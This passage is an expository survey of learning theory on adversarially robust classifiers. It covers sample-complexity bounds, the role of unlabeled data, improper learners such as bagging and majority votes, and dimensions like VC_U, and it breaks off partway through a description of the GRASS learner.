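# Unlabeled data and advance sight of test inputs in adversarially robust learning: what is guaranteed and how it compares with practice

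## Robust learning and the three kinds of unlabeled data

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. Machine-learned classifiers are often accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change the label by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. As an example from outside the laboratory, Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, cites small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. A classifier is adversarially robust if it stays correct on an input and on every altered version that the attacker could substitute for it.

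Training a classifier takes labeled examples, and labels cost money. A radiologist, for example, has to read each medical scan. Learning theorists have long asked whether unlabeled inputs, which are cheap, can replace some of the labels. For ordinary, non-robust learning, the answer has mostly been no.

### The attacker and the robust error

A data source draws pairs (x, y) at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. Here x is a natural input, meaning one the attacker has not changed, and its label y is 0 or 1. The attacker may replace x with any member of a set U(x). The learner knows U, the perturbation map, which assigns such a set to each input. For images, U(x) often contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small radius r, but the theory is much more general. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC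 Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) requires only that x belong to U(x).

The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that the attacker can make it err on a random natural input:

R_U(h) = P( some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y )

If U(x) contains only x, the attacker can't change the input and the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Otherwise, the robust error can be much higher than the ordinary error. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the label is 1 for inputs of 5 or more and 0 otherwise, and the attacker can shift an input by up to 1. A classifier that follows this labeling rule makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust error is 20% because the attacker can push any input between 4 and 6 across the boundary.

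### What counts as learning

No learner does well on every possible labeling rule, so the theory compares it with a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a given architecture. The setting is realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error. In the agnostic setting, H need not contain such a classifier, and the theory compares the learner with the best classifier in H, whose robust error is η. In the example above, if H is the set of all thresholds, η is 20%. If the source produced no numbers between 4 and 6, the threshold at 5 would have zero robust error and the setting would be realizable.

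The standard criterion of success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Given an error target ε and a failure probability δ, a learner succeeds with n examples if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, its output has robust error at most ε (η + ε in the agnostic setting). The same n must work for every distribution the setting allows, so this is called distribution-free learning. The smallest such n is the sample complexity.

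The obvious procedure is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which returns the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training, the main practical defense, fits a network to the training inputs and attacked versions of them. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) treats it as a heuristic for RERM.

RERM is a proper learner, meaning it must output a member of H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several members. In ordinary learning the distinction hardly matters, because the member of H with the fewest training errors is close to optimal. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some very simple classes and perturbation maps, no proper learner succeeds against an attacker, however many examples it gets.

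### VC dimension and the ordinary price of learning

The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Sutherland (2025) works this out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* for thresholds on a line, the classifiers that output 1 from some point upward. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so d = 1. Intervals, which output 1 between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere, have d = 2. An interval can cover both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot cover the outer two of three points without covering the middle one. For linear classifiers on inputs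 with p coordinates, d is p + 1.

In ordinary learning the sample complexity is, up to constant factors,

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, and
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting,

or d/ε and d/ε² for short. Halving the error target doubles the bill in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic one.

Learning a threshold shows where the 1/ε comes from. Let t be the true threshold, and consider two stretches, one just above t and one just below, that each hold a share ε of the inputs. Once the sample contains a point from each stretch, every threshold that fits the sample lies between those two points and errs on at most a share ε of inputs. The chance that n random examples miss at least one of the stretches is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below δ once n reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 369 examples. The 1/ε² comes from noisy labels. A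 learner may have to decide whether a label is 1 with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy labels.

The known bounds for robust learning were far worse until recently. In August 2026 Montasser proved the realizable bound d/ε for every perturbation map. A month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved both bounds, d/ε and d/ε². Both papers use improper learners and only labeled data, so a result showing that unlabeled data helps must now improve on these bounds.

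### Natural inputs, attacked batches and arbitrary test inputs

In this field, "unlabeled data" can mean three things, which differ in who chose the inputs and what the learner must do with them.

A hospital might train a classifier on scans its radiologists have read, while its archive also holds thousands of scans that nobody has read. The unread scans are natural inputs from the same source as the training scans, and a learner that uses them is semi-supervised. It can estimate the distribution of inputs from them. Because it knows U, it can also work out the sets U(x) from which a future attacker must choose. It has no information about what any attacker will do, and it must output one classifier for all future scans.

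Now suppose a batch of new scans comes in and an attacker has already altered each of them within its U(x). A transductive learner receives the whole batch together with the training set and has to label only those scans. Vapnik pioneered transductive learning in the late 1970s, without an attacker. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) describes his version, in which the learner sees a set of random inputs, with labels for a random part of them, and must label the rest. With an attacker, the learner sees the altered scan z but never the natural scan x. It knows that z lies in U(x) for some x from the familiar source, and that the attacker can no longer change anything. It therefore has to be right on only one altered version of each scan, whereas a classifier for all future inputs has to be right on every version. Montasser's thesis gives a simple learner for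 this situation, with an error bound exponentially smaller than the best one then available for ordinary supervised robust learning. The 2026 bounds have removed most of that difference.

The scans might also come from anywhere, such as another hospital with different machines or an attacker under no restriction. The test inputs then need not resemble the training data, so no learner can guarantee correct labels for all of them. But a learner can still compare the two sets of inputs and detect where they differ, so the guarantees for this case let it abstain. In the version called PQ learning, labeled examples come from a distribution P and unlabeled test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q, and the learner must rarely err on Q and rarely abstain on P.

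### What unlabeled data saves in ordinary learning

The classical results assume no attacker. Many of them study an idealized semi-supervised learner that knows the distribution of inputs exactly, as if it had unlimited unlabeled data. If even this learner needs as many labels as a supervised one, no real collection of unlabeled data will reduce the number needed.

Ben-David and colleagues proved an early result of this kind. For thresholds and for unions of intervals on a line, knowing the input distribution, when it is smooth, reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that the same holds for every class and every input distribution.

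For the worst input distribution, at least, there is a general reason that unlabeled data does not help. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, point out that the standard hard case for learners uses one fixed distribution on d points that H shatters, so a learner can know that distribution and gain nothing. Shattering means that every labeling of the points is possible, so the label of one point gives no clue to the label of another. Suppose one point has most of the probability and the others evenly share the remaining 4ε. A learner that has seen labels for only half of these rare points must guess on the rest, and so errs on about a fraction ε of inputs. Seeing half of them takes on the order of d/ε labeled examples.

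Unlabeled data can save more labels when the input distribution is easier. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proves an upper bound on the saving and shows that large savings do occur. The bound covers classes of finite VC dimension d that contain the two constant classifiers. For each such class, there is a supervised learner that reaches error 2ε on every input distribution with at most about d·log(1/ε) times as many labels as the best learner tailored to that distribution needs to reach error ε.

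For the large savings, they used classifiers that each read one bit of an n-bit string, so classifier i outputs bit i. Golovnev and colleagues later measured the gap for this class on a distribution where one bit is 1 half of the time and every other bit is 1 only rarely, say one time in a hundred. A learner that knows which bit is the frequent one only has to decide whether the target is that bit or a rare one, since the rare bits are almost always 0 and so nearly interchangeable. The number of labels it needs does not grow with n. A learner without this knowledge needs on the order of log n labels, because when n is large, many rare bits agree with a few labels by luck. The VC dimension d of this class is log₂ n, rounded down, so the saving is a factor of about d, as large as the upper bound permits. For the class of all functions on a domain, Golovnev and colleagues found no gap, so the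 saving depends on the structure of a class as well as on its VC dimension.

The gap becomes infinite with strings of unlimited length. Darnstädt and colleagues built a family of input distributions on which a semi-supervised learner needs a number of labels that depends only on ε and δ, while no fixed number of labels lets a supervised learner do noticeably better than guessing.

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) showed in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that if the amount of unlabeled data has a limit set by the amount of labeled data, a semi-supervised learner can solve only problems that a supervised learner can also solve. Suppose a semi-supervised learner succeeds with ℓ labeled and u unlabeled examples. A supervised learner with ℓ + u labeled examples can ignore u of the labels and run the same procedure, so it succeeds too. The bit-string family falls outside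 this result only because its strings can be arbitrarily long, and the number of unlabeled inputs needed grows with their length.

Göpfert and colleagues consider unlabeled data helpful only if it makes the excess error fall at a faster rate as ℓ grows. An improvement by a constant factor, even one as large as d, does not count. No problem meets this standard if the learner must handle all distributions. Restricting only the inputs is not enough either if the labels can still be noisy in either direction, because distinguishing a label probability of ½ + α from ½ − α requires labels, however much the learner knows about the inputs.

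Their exceptions link the labels to the distribution of inputs. In one, there are only two possible inputs, and the probability that an input has label 1 equals the probability of drawing that input. The more frequent input should therefore be labeled 1, and counting inputs is enough to find it. A supervised learner's excess error falls as 1/√ℓ, while a learner with ℓ² unlabeled inputs achieves 1/ℓ without needing its labels. A second construction mixes this problem with an ordinary one, so that labels remain necessary. Unlabeled data still improves the rate from 1/√ℓ to 1/ℓ, but no further, however much is added. Göpfert and colleagues call these examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

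In practice, people assume a relationship between inputs and labels, most often that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. This assumption can lead to a worse classifier. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped clusters of unequal width, each with its own label. The best threshold misclassifies about 17% of inputs, while the threshold where inputs are sparsest between the clusters misclassifies about 21%.

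In *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) consider every error guarantee that a learner could certify from unlabeled data alone, without knowing the input distribution in advance. They prove that one semi-supervised learner can match all of these guarantees, up to a constant factor in the error, with no extra labels and quadratically more unlabeled inputs. However, a learner that can access the hypothesis class only through a procedure for minimizing training error must call that procedure more than polynomially many times to keep the increase in labels substantially below quadratic.

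### Why robustness might change the answer

Ordinary learning gives an unlabeled input little to say about which classifier is right, unless someone adds an assumption about labels. Robust learning contains such an assumption from the start. A classifier h is robustly correct on (x, y) when two things hold: h(x) = y, and h gives the same answer everywhere in U(x). Only the first involves the label. The robust error splits accordingly:

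R_U(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y ) + P( h(x) = y and h is not constant on U(x) )

In the realizable setting, the target classifier is constant on U(x) for almost every natural input x. The learner can therefore use a single unlabeled input x to rule out every classifier in H that is not constant on U(x), without knowing x's label.

In the earlier example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, none fall between 4 and 6, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 1. An unlabeled input at 3.9 rules out every threshold above 2.9 and up to 4.9, because the attacker could move the input across it. With enough unlabeled inputs on both sides, the only candidates left are thresholds very close to 5 and the two constant classifiers. One label from each side is then enough to choose between a threshold near 5 and the constant classifiers. If the two sides are equally likely, six random labeled examples include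 both sides with probability 97%, whereas the general argument for thresholds required 369 examples.

This source is favorable. If the numbers fell into many small clusters with wide gaps between them, a threshold in any gap would be stable, and the learner would again need labels to choose among the gaps. The number of labels that stability checks can save in the worst case depends on both the class and the perturbation map. Attias and colleagues showed that, in the realizable setting, the number of labels a semi-supervised robust learner needs scales with the whole-set dimension VC_U, the size of the largest set of inputs whose entire perturbation sets H can label in every way. VC_U can be far smaller than d. Their learner uses labels for the simpler task of classifying natural inputs correctly and unlabeled inputs for robustness. Robust self-training uses the two kinds of data similarly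 for neural networks.

The label-discarding argument of Göpfert and colleagues applies here unchanged, so a semi-supervised robust learner needs at least as many examples in total, labeled and unlabeled, as a supervised robust learner needs labeled ones. The learner of Attias and colleagues is consistent with this lower bound, since it uses about as many unlabeled inputs as a supervised learner would use labeled ones.

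## How many labels are needed without unlabeled data

The supervised learners that reach the 2026 bounds of d/ε and d/ε² work by training many classifiers and combining their votes.

### Why one classifier from the class can fail

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class with VC dimension d = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

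Three inputs a, b and c have perturbation sets U(a), U(b) and U(c) that do not overlap. Each of three classifiers outputs 0 at a single point, its flaw, and 1 everywhere else. The first has its flaw in U(a), the second in U(b) and the third in U(c), and no flaw is at a, b or c. All labels are 1, so every classifier is right on every natural input. The source produces only two of the three inputs, equally often, and the learner gets one example, say a. It can discard the first classifier, because an attacker could move a to the flaw. But the example does not show whether the source's other input is b or c, so the learner has an even chance of choosing a classifier that fails under attack on half of the inputs the source produces. Its robust error is 25% on average, although one of the three classifiers has zero robust error.

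The general construction has 3m inputs, and each classifier has flaws near m of them. The source uses 2m of the inputs, and the learner sees m examples. For every proper learner, there is a source on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The class has d = 1 because no two members share a flaw. If one member outputs 0 at two points, no other member outputs 0 at either, so the class cannot label the two points in all four ways. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for every m into one class, still with d = 1, that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples.

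RERM fails here too. The usual argument for it is that, with enough data, every member's robust error on the sample is close to its true robust error. This does not hold in the full version of the construction, where any set of natural inputs has a member with flaws near exactly those inputs. A learner that is allowed to combine members by majority vote can avoid this failure. At most one member outputs 0 at any point, so a majority of any three members outputs 1 everywhere.

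### The 2019 learner

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation map. Their bound on the number of examples depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. d* is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs take every possible combination of labels as the input varies. For thresholds on a line d* is 1, because the higher of two thresholds never outputs 1 where the lower outputs 0. For linear classifiers d* equals d. In general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach that value.

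The learner works in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every group of about d training examples and keep all the resulting classifiers.
2. Collect every perturbation of every training input. There may be infinitely many, but the classifiers from step 1 can respond to them in only finitely many ways, so keep one representative point for each way. The number of representatives depends on d*.
3. Combine the classifiers by boosting. Put weights on the representatives, pick a classifier that errs on less than a third of the total weight, raise the weights where it errs, and repeat. In the end, at least 5/9 of the picks are right at each representative, and so at every perturbation of every training input.
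4. Draw about d* of the picks at random and output their majority vote. With that many, the share of correct votes at any point shifts by less than 1/18, so the majority stays right.

Step 3 needs a suitable classifier for every weighting, and standard learning theory guarantees one. If we draw about d representatives at random according to the weights and run RERM on the training examples they came from, the resulting classifier is correct at all the drawn points. Because the class has VC dimension d, it is unlikely that any classifier in the class is correct on all of these points but wrong on a third of the weight.

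The final vote combines d* classifiers, each trained on about d examples, so it depends on about d·d* training examples. A classifier that makes no robust errors on m examples, and can be reconstructed from k of them, has robust error of at most about (k log m + log(1/δ))/m. On the order of d·d*/ε examples are therefore enough in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors, and d·d*/ε² in the agnostic setting.

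For a class with d = 10, d* can be as high as 2,047, which makes the bound about 2,000 times the ordinary one. With m examples, the learner also calls RERM on the order of m^d times, which is about 10³⁰ calls for d = 10 and m = 1,000. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a different learner, or a better analysis of their own learner, could give a bound that is linear in d.

### Binomial bagging

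The two 2026 papers answered yes. Both keep the vote but replace boosting with bagging, a heuristic from 1996 that trains the same procedure on many random subsamples and combines the results. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version they call binomial bagging. In the realizable setting it has three steps:

1. List all 2^m subsets of the m training examples. This amounts to flipping a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, so a typical subset holds about half of the data.
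2. Run RERM on each subset.
3. Label any input z by majority vote of the 2^m classifiers.

To see how often the vote fails, we leave out each example (x_i, y_i) in turn and run the procedure on the remaining m − 1. The example is hard if the resulting vote is wrong anywhere in U(x_i), and we then pick one such point z_i in U(x_i). Let q be the number of hard examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d for any m and any perturbation map, provided some member of H fits the sample robustly.

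The proof uses the fact that if RERM trains a classifier on a subset containing example i, the classifier is correct on all of U(x_i), including z_i. A classifier can therefore be wrong at z_i only if its subset omits example i.

The first half of the proof shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. Half of all subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are the ones that vote when example i is removed. The vote is wrong at z_i, so at least half of these classifiers, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers, are wrong there. This holds for every hard example, so the average classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q points, at least 1/16 of the classifiers must be wrong at q/5 points or more.

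The second half shows that this cannot happen when q is large. Each classifier has a pattern of right and wrong answers on the q points. Because H has VC dimension d, it can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. This is Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But all of these subsets omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two numbers gives

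2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

The count does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets, because it involves only one fixed point per hard example. The proof thereby avoids the problem that defeats a single RERM. An attacker facing one classifier can look for that classifier's own flaws, but to defeat the vote, the attacker must find one point where half of the classifiers are wrong. In the class of flawed classifiers, each is fragile near many inputs, but no two are fragile at the same point.

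Montasser proves a general bound of this kind for classifiers trained by running RERM on many independent samples of n examples each. For a random natural input, the probability that some single perturbation fools at least a fraction θ of these classifiers is at most on the order of d/(θ²n). The robust error of a single classifier, however, need not shrink as n grows.

The bound on hard examples also bounds the error on new inputs. The procedure treats all examples alike, so its expected robust error after training on m − 1 examples equals the expected share of hard examples among m, which is at most 60d/m. The constant 60 works for every d, but the inequality often gives a smaller one. For d = 10, the inequality already fails at q = 350, so 35,000 examples bring the expected robust error below 1%.

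A bound on the expected error still allows an occasional bad outcome. To control that, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the procedure on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1 and take a majority vote over the results. With probability at least 1 − δ the robust error is then at most ε once m is on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Montasser reaches the same bound with a different method. He draws each subsample with replacement from an initial portion of the data, and he bounds how often two independently trained classifiers err on the same input.

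No learner can improve on this bound for all perturbation maps, because when the attacker can change nothing, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning, which already requires this many examples. The result concerns worst cases, so robust learning can still require more examples than ordinary learning on a particular data distribution. One example is a pair of Gaussian clusters that are unusually easy to learn without an attacker.

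The bound also improves on earlier results for easier versions of the problem. When perturbation sets have at most k members, the earlier bound was about d·log(k)/ε. When the learner is compared only with classifiers that withstand a slightly stronger attacker, the earlier bound grew with the number of input coordinates p, and the new one does not.

For some classes, the majority vote can be converted into a member of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number k_p, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members of H, some member of H agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection disagrees with that vote. When k_p is finite, a proper learner succeeds with on the order of (k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class of flawed classifiers has no finite projection number. In a large collection from one of its constructions,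 at most one member is flawed at any point, so the majority vote has no flaws, but every member of the class has flaws.

### When no classifier fits the data

In the agnostic setting, RERM may not fit every example it trains on, so the property behind the counting proof fails. A majority vote is also too crude, because it discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of classifiers that output 1, which they call the score, and learn from data where to set the cutoff. Their learner works as follows:

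1. Divide the sample into thirds of k examples each.
2. For every t from k to 2k − 1, run binomial bagging on the first t examples and record the score it gives to each input.
3. Average these k scores.
4. On the last third, choose the cutoff that gives the fewest robust errors. Output 1 wherever the average score reaches the cutoff.

The analysis compares the examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. On the examples it keeps, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best member of H would. A coin flip decides whether each example is kept or omitted, so on fixed points the errors on the two groups can differ by only about √(dm) in total. Ignoring the first small part α of the loss on each example reduces that difference to about d/α, which no longer grows with m. The learner itself uses neither α nor d nor η. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most η plus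 a constant times

√(η(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

This is called a first-order bound because it improves as η gets smaller. For example, if d = 10 and δ = 5%, then d + log(1/δ) is about 13. With 13,000 examples and the constant set to 1, the excess over η is 0.1 percentage points when η = 0, about 0.4 points when η = 1% and about 1.5 points when η = 20%. For any η, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to reduce the excess to ε, as in ordinary learning.

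Montasser also gives an agnostic learner. It calls RERM once to find the largest subset of the sample that some member of H fits robustly, then boosts his bagging learner on that subset. Its bound on the excess robust error is larger by a factor of about log m and does not shrink with η.

### How many training runs the vote needs

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. About d* classifiers, each trained on a randomly chosen subset, can closely match the full vote at every point an attacker might pick. Montasser's learner calls RERM on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri need on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls for each of the stretches of data they vote over. These calls are independent and can run in parallel, whereas the boosting rounds in the 2019 learner must run in sequence.

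Ordinary learning needs far fewer. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks a member of H with the fewest ordinary errors on the sample, needs about d·log(1/ε)/ε examples on some sources. Bagging removes the factor log(1/ε), and *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that 18·ln(2m/δ) subsamples are enough for m examples. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 233 runs, whatever the class. Later work has reduced the number to three. A vote among ordinary classifiers only has to be right on most random inputs, so it may be wrong at any point the source rarely produces, and an attacker can send the learner to exactly those points.

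Montasser proves that learners that know H only through the classifiers RERM returns cannot avoid the dependence on d*, however they combine those classifiers. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. Every input has a default label, and at most one member of the class gives that input a different label. The learner can distinguish members only by their outputs. For nearly every member, the attacker can move a natural input with label y to a point whose default label is y but where that member gives a different label. One member, the target, always gives the default label at these points, so it has zero robust error. The class is so large that many wrong members still fit the training sample,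 and RERM may return any of them.

Suppose the learner makes two calls and gets back members u and v, which output 0 and 1 at a test point. Either the default is 1 and u dissents, or the default is 0 and v dissents. The attacker can arrange either case, depending on the true label, and the construction scrambles the inputs so that nothing else distinguishes them. The learner is therefore wrong about half of the time. A third member would reveal the default, because at least two of the three must agree with it. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 members can dissent at a point, so 2(2^d − 1) returned members can split evenly. One more brings the total to d*, and the majority is then always right.

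The number of training runs is modest for many familiar classes, because d* equals d for linear classifiers and is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks of threshold units. Where d* is exponential in d, the number of labeled examples stays proportional to d, but the number of training runs becomes very large. In practice, each run would be a round of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would make them more robust.

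### The cost for one class and one attacker

The bound d/ε is right for a learner that must cope with the worst perturbation map, but a particular pair of H and U can require far fewer labels, and a stronger attacker sometimes makes learning easier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give an extreme case in which H contains every classifier and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Here d is infinite, but only a constant classifier can withstand the attacker, so a single labeled example is enough to determine which constant to output. In a more natural case, inputs have infinitely many features, H contains the linear classifiers through the origin, and the attacker can change all but k features at will. Again d is infinite, but on the order of k examples are enough because the learner can ignore the features the attacker controls.

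The 2019 paper gave a lower bound that adapts to the pair, the robust shattering dimension RS_U. It is the largest k for which there are points z_1, …, z_k with two properties:

- For each i there are two natural inputs, x_i⁰ and x_i¹, whose perturbation sets both contain z_i.
- For every choice of labels y_1, …, y_k, some member of H outputs y_i on the whole of U(x_i^{y_i}), for all i at once.

Suppose the source picks a secret label y_i for each i and then produces x_i^{y_i} with that label. If the training sample lacks the i-th input, the attacker can present z_i whatever the true label is, so the learner has to guess. The lower bound for ordinary learning then applies with RS_U in place of d, so every supervised robust learner needs on the order of (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

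For thresholds on a line and an attacker who can shift an input by up to 1, RS_U is 1. The attacker can reach z = 5 from the natural inputs 4 and 6. A threshold at 5 outputs 1 on everything the attacker can reach from 6, and a threshold just above 5 outputs 0 on everything the attacker can reach from 4. RS_U is also 1 when H contains every classifier and the attacker can change any input into any other, although d is then infinite.

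If the two natural inputs in the definition of RS_U must be the same, it reduces to the whole-set dimension VC_U, so VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ d. VC_U can be 0 even for a class that no supervised learner can learn robustly, such as one built from touching balls. In the realizable setting, a supervised learner needs between about RS_U/ε and d/ε labeled examples for a given pair. A semi-supervised learner whose number of labels scales with VC_U needs fewer labels by a factor of at least about RS_U/VC_U, up to logarithmic factors, and at most about d/VC_U.

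The 2022 paper determined where in this range the number of labels needed falls, up to logarithmic factors, using a more complicated quantity D_U. This quantity is defined using a graph whose vertices are all the datasets of n labeled examples that some member of H fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets if they share all but one example and the two remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. An attacker could present a point from the overlap, and a learner that knows only the shared examples could not tell which dataset it came from. A learner therefore acts as a rule that directs each edge toward the dataset whose label it will predict. The learner's expected error is at most the largest number of examples, for any one dataset, that have an edge pointing away from that dataset, divided by n.

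Montasser and colleagues choose the directions that minimize this largest count. Given 2n − 1 examples, the resulting learner has a worst-case expected error at most four times that of any other learner given n. They define D_U as the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every choice of directions leaves some dataset with a count of at least n/3. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of D_U/ε and at most about D_U/ε times a squared logarithm. They conjectured that D_U never exceeds a constant times d, and Montasser's 2026 bound proves this.

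The graph learner uses U at every input, while RERM, adversarial training, the 2019 learner and bagging use it only at the training inputs. For some pairs, that limitation prevents robust learning. In one example from the 2022 paper, each number i has an input labeled 1, an input labeled 0 and a point z_i between them. A coin flip decides which of the two inputs the attacker can move to z_i. A learner that knows U can work out the right answer at each z_i without any training examples. A learner that sees U only at its training inputs has to guess at every z_i it has not seen, and for any sample size there is a U on which its expected robust error is at least 1/6. The 2026 bounds do not apply to this class, because H can label the points z_i in every possible way and d is infinite.

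No one has found an exact formula for the number of labels a given pair needs. D_U is hard to compute because it involves every way of directing a graph of datasets, and the upper and lower bounds it gives differ by logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that RS_U can stay bounded while D_U grows without limit, which would rule out RS_U as the answer. Their own candidate is a simpler dimension that ignores the directions, defined as the largest n for which there is a finite set of n-example datasets where every example in every dataset belongs to an edge within the set. When the attacker can change nothing, this dimension equals d. Hanneke and Shaeiri list proving or refuting that conjecture among the problems their result leaves open.

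## A two-stage learner that saves labels

Attias and colleagues propose GRASS, the Generic Adversarially-Robust Semi-Supervised learner. It learns an ordinary classifier from a few labeled examples, uses it to pseudo-label a large unlabeled sample, and then trains a robust classifier on that sample.

### The whole-set dimension

The number of labels GRASS needs depends on VC_U, the largest k for which H shatters the perturbation sets of some inputs x_1, …, x_k. Shattering means that for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_k, some member of H outputs y_i on all of U(x_i) for every i.

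For thresholds on a line and an attacker who can shift an input by up to 1, VC_U is 1. The attacker can move the input 5 anywhere between 4 and 6. A threshold at 4 outputs 1 on that whole interval, and a threshold just above 6 outputs 0 on it.

Two inputs with overlapping perturbation sets can't both belong to a shattered collection, because some hypothesis in the class would have to give a shared point both labels. A stronger attacker has larger perturbation sets, so strengthening the attacker can lower VC_U but never raise it, and has no effect on d. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, VC_U is at most 1, even when d is infinite.

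For linear classifiers, VC_U can be much smaller than d. Suppose natural inputs have p coordinates and length at most 1, and the attacker can move an input up to a distance r in any direction. Then VC_U is about 1/r², however large p is, while d is p + 1. With r = 0.1 and p = 10,000, VC_U is about 100 and d is 10,001.

### When the learner knows which inputs can occur

Attias and colleagues begin with an easier problem in which the learner knows the support of the input distribution, meaning the set of inputs that the source can produce. The learner then works in two steps:

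1. Discard every member of H that is not constant on U(x) for some x in the support.
2. Learn what remains as an ordinary class, ignoring the attacker.

The first step keeps the target because the target has zero robust error. The classifiers it keeps are constant on each perturbation set, so their robust error equals their ordinary error. A majority vote over them is also constant on each perturbation set, so the learner can use an improper method in the second step without losing robustness.

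The survivors can shatter a set of inputs from the support only if H can label the whole perturbation sets of those inputs in every way. Their VC dimension on the support is therefore at most VC_U, and an optimal ordinary learner needs on the order of

(VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε

labels. No learner can do better in general, because the argument of Golovnev and colleagues for ordinary learning also applies to a source that produces only inputs whose perturbation sets H shatters.

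A finite unlabeled sample does not show the whole support. If the learner kept the members that are constant around every sampled input, some of them might still change their output around inputs the sample missed. GRASS handles this by assessing each member at one input at a time.

### Classifiers that are undefined at some inputs

For each h in H, GRASS defines a version h*. If h is constant on U(x), then h*(x) = h(x). Otherwise h*(x) is undefined, and the learner counts it as an error whatever the label, because an attacker could make h err there. For the threshold at 5 and an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 1, h* is 0 below 4, undefined from 4 up to 6, and 1 from 6 upward.

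Learning theorists call such functions partial concepts. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran developed a theory of them in 2021, mainly to express assumptions about the data. The VC dimension of a partial class is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. For the class of all h*, this equals VC_U, because h* is defined at all of x_1, …, x_k only if h is constant on each point's perturbation set.

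Partial classes are harder to learn than their dimension suggests, because minimizing training error can fail. Attias and colleagues give an example with 2m equally likely inputs, all labeled 1, whose perturbation sets all share a point. H contains every function, so d is at least 2m, but VC_U is 1 because any two perturbation sets overlap. Given m labeled examples, RERM may return a function that outputs 1 on every point the attacker can reach from the training inputs and random labels elsewhere. The sample misses at least half of the inputs, so on average this function misclassifies at least a quarter of all inputs, even without an attack.

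A different kind of learner needs only one label here. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced it for ordinary classes, and it works as follows for partial ones:

1. Take the m training inputs together with the new input, and list every fully defined pattern of labels that the partial class gives these m + 1 points.
2. Draw an edge between two patterns if they differ at exactly one point.
3. Direct the edges so that as few as possible lead away from any one pattern.
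4. Find the patterns that agree with the m known labels. If there is only one, use its label for the new input. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the learner uses the label of the pattern that the edge points to.

In the example, the only fully defined patterns are all 1s and all 0s, so a single label of 1 settles every other input.

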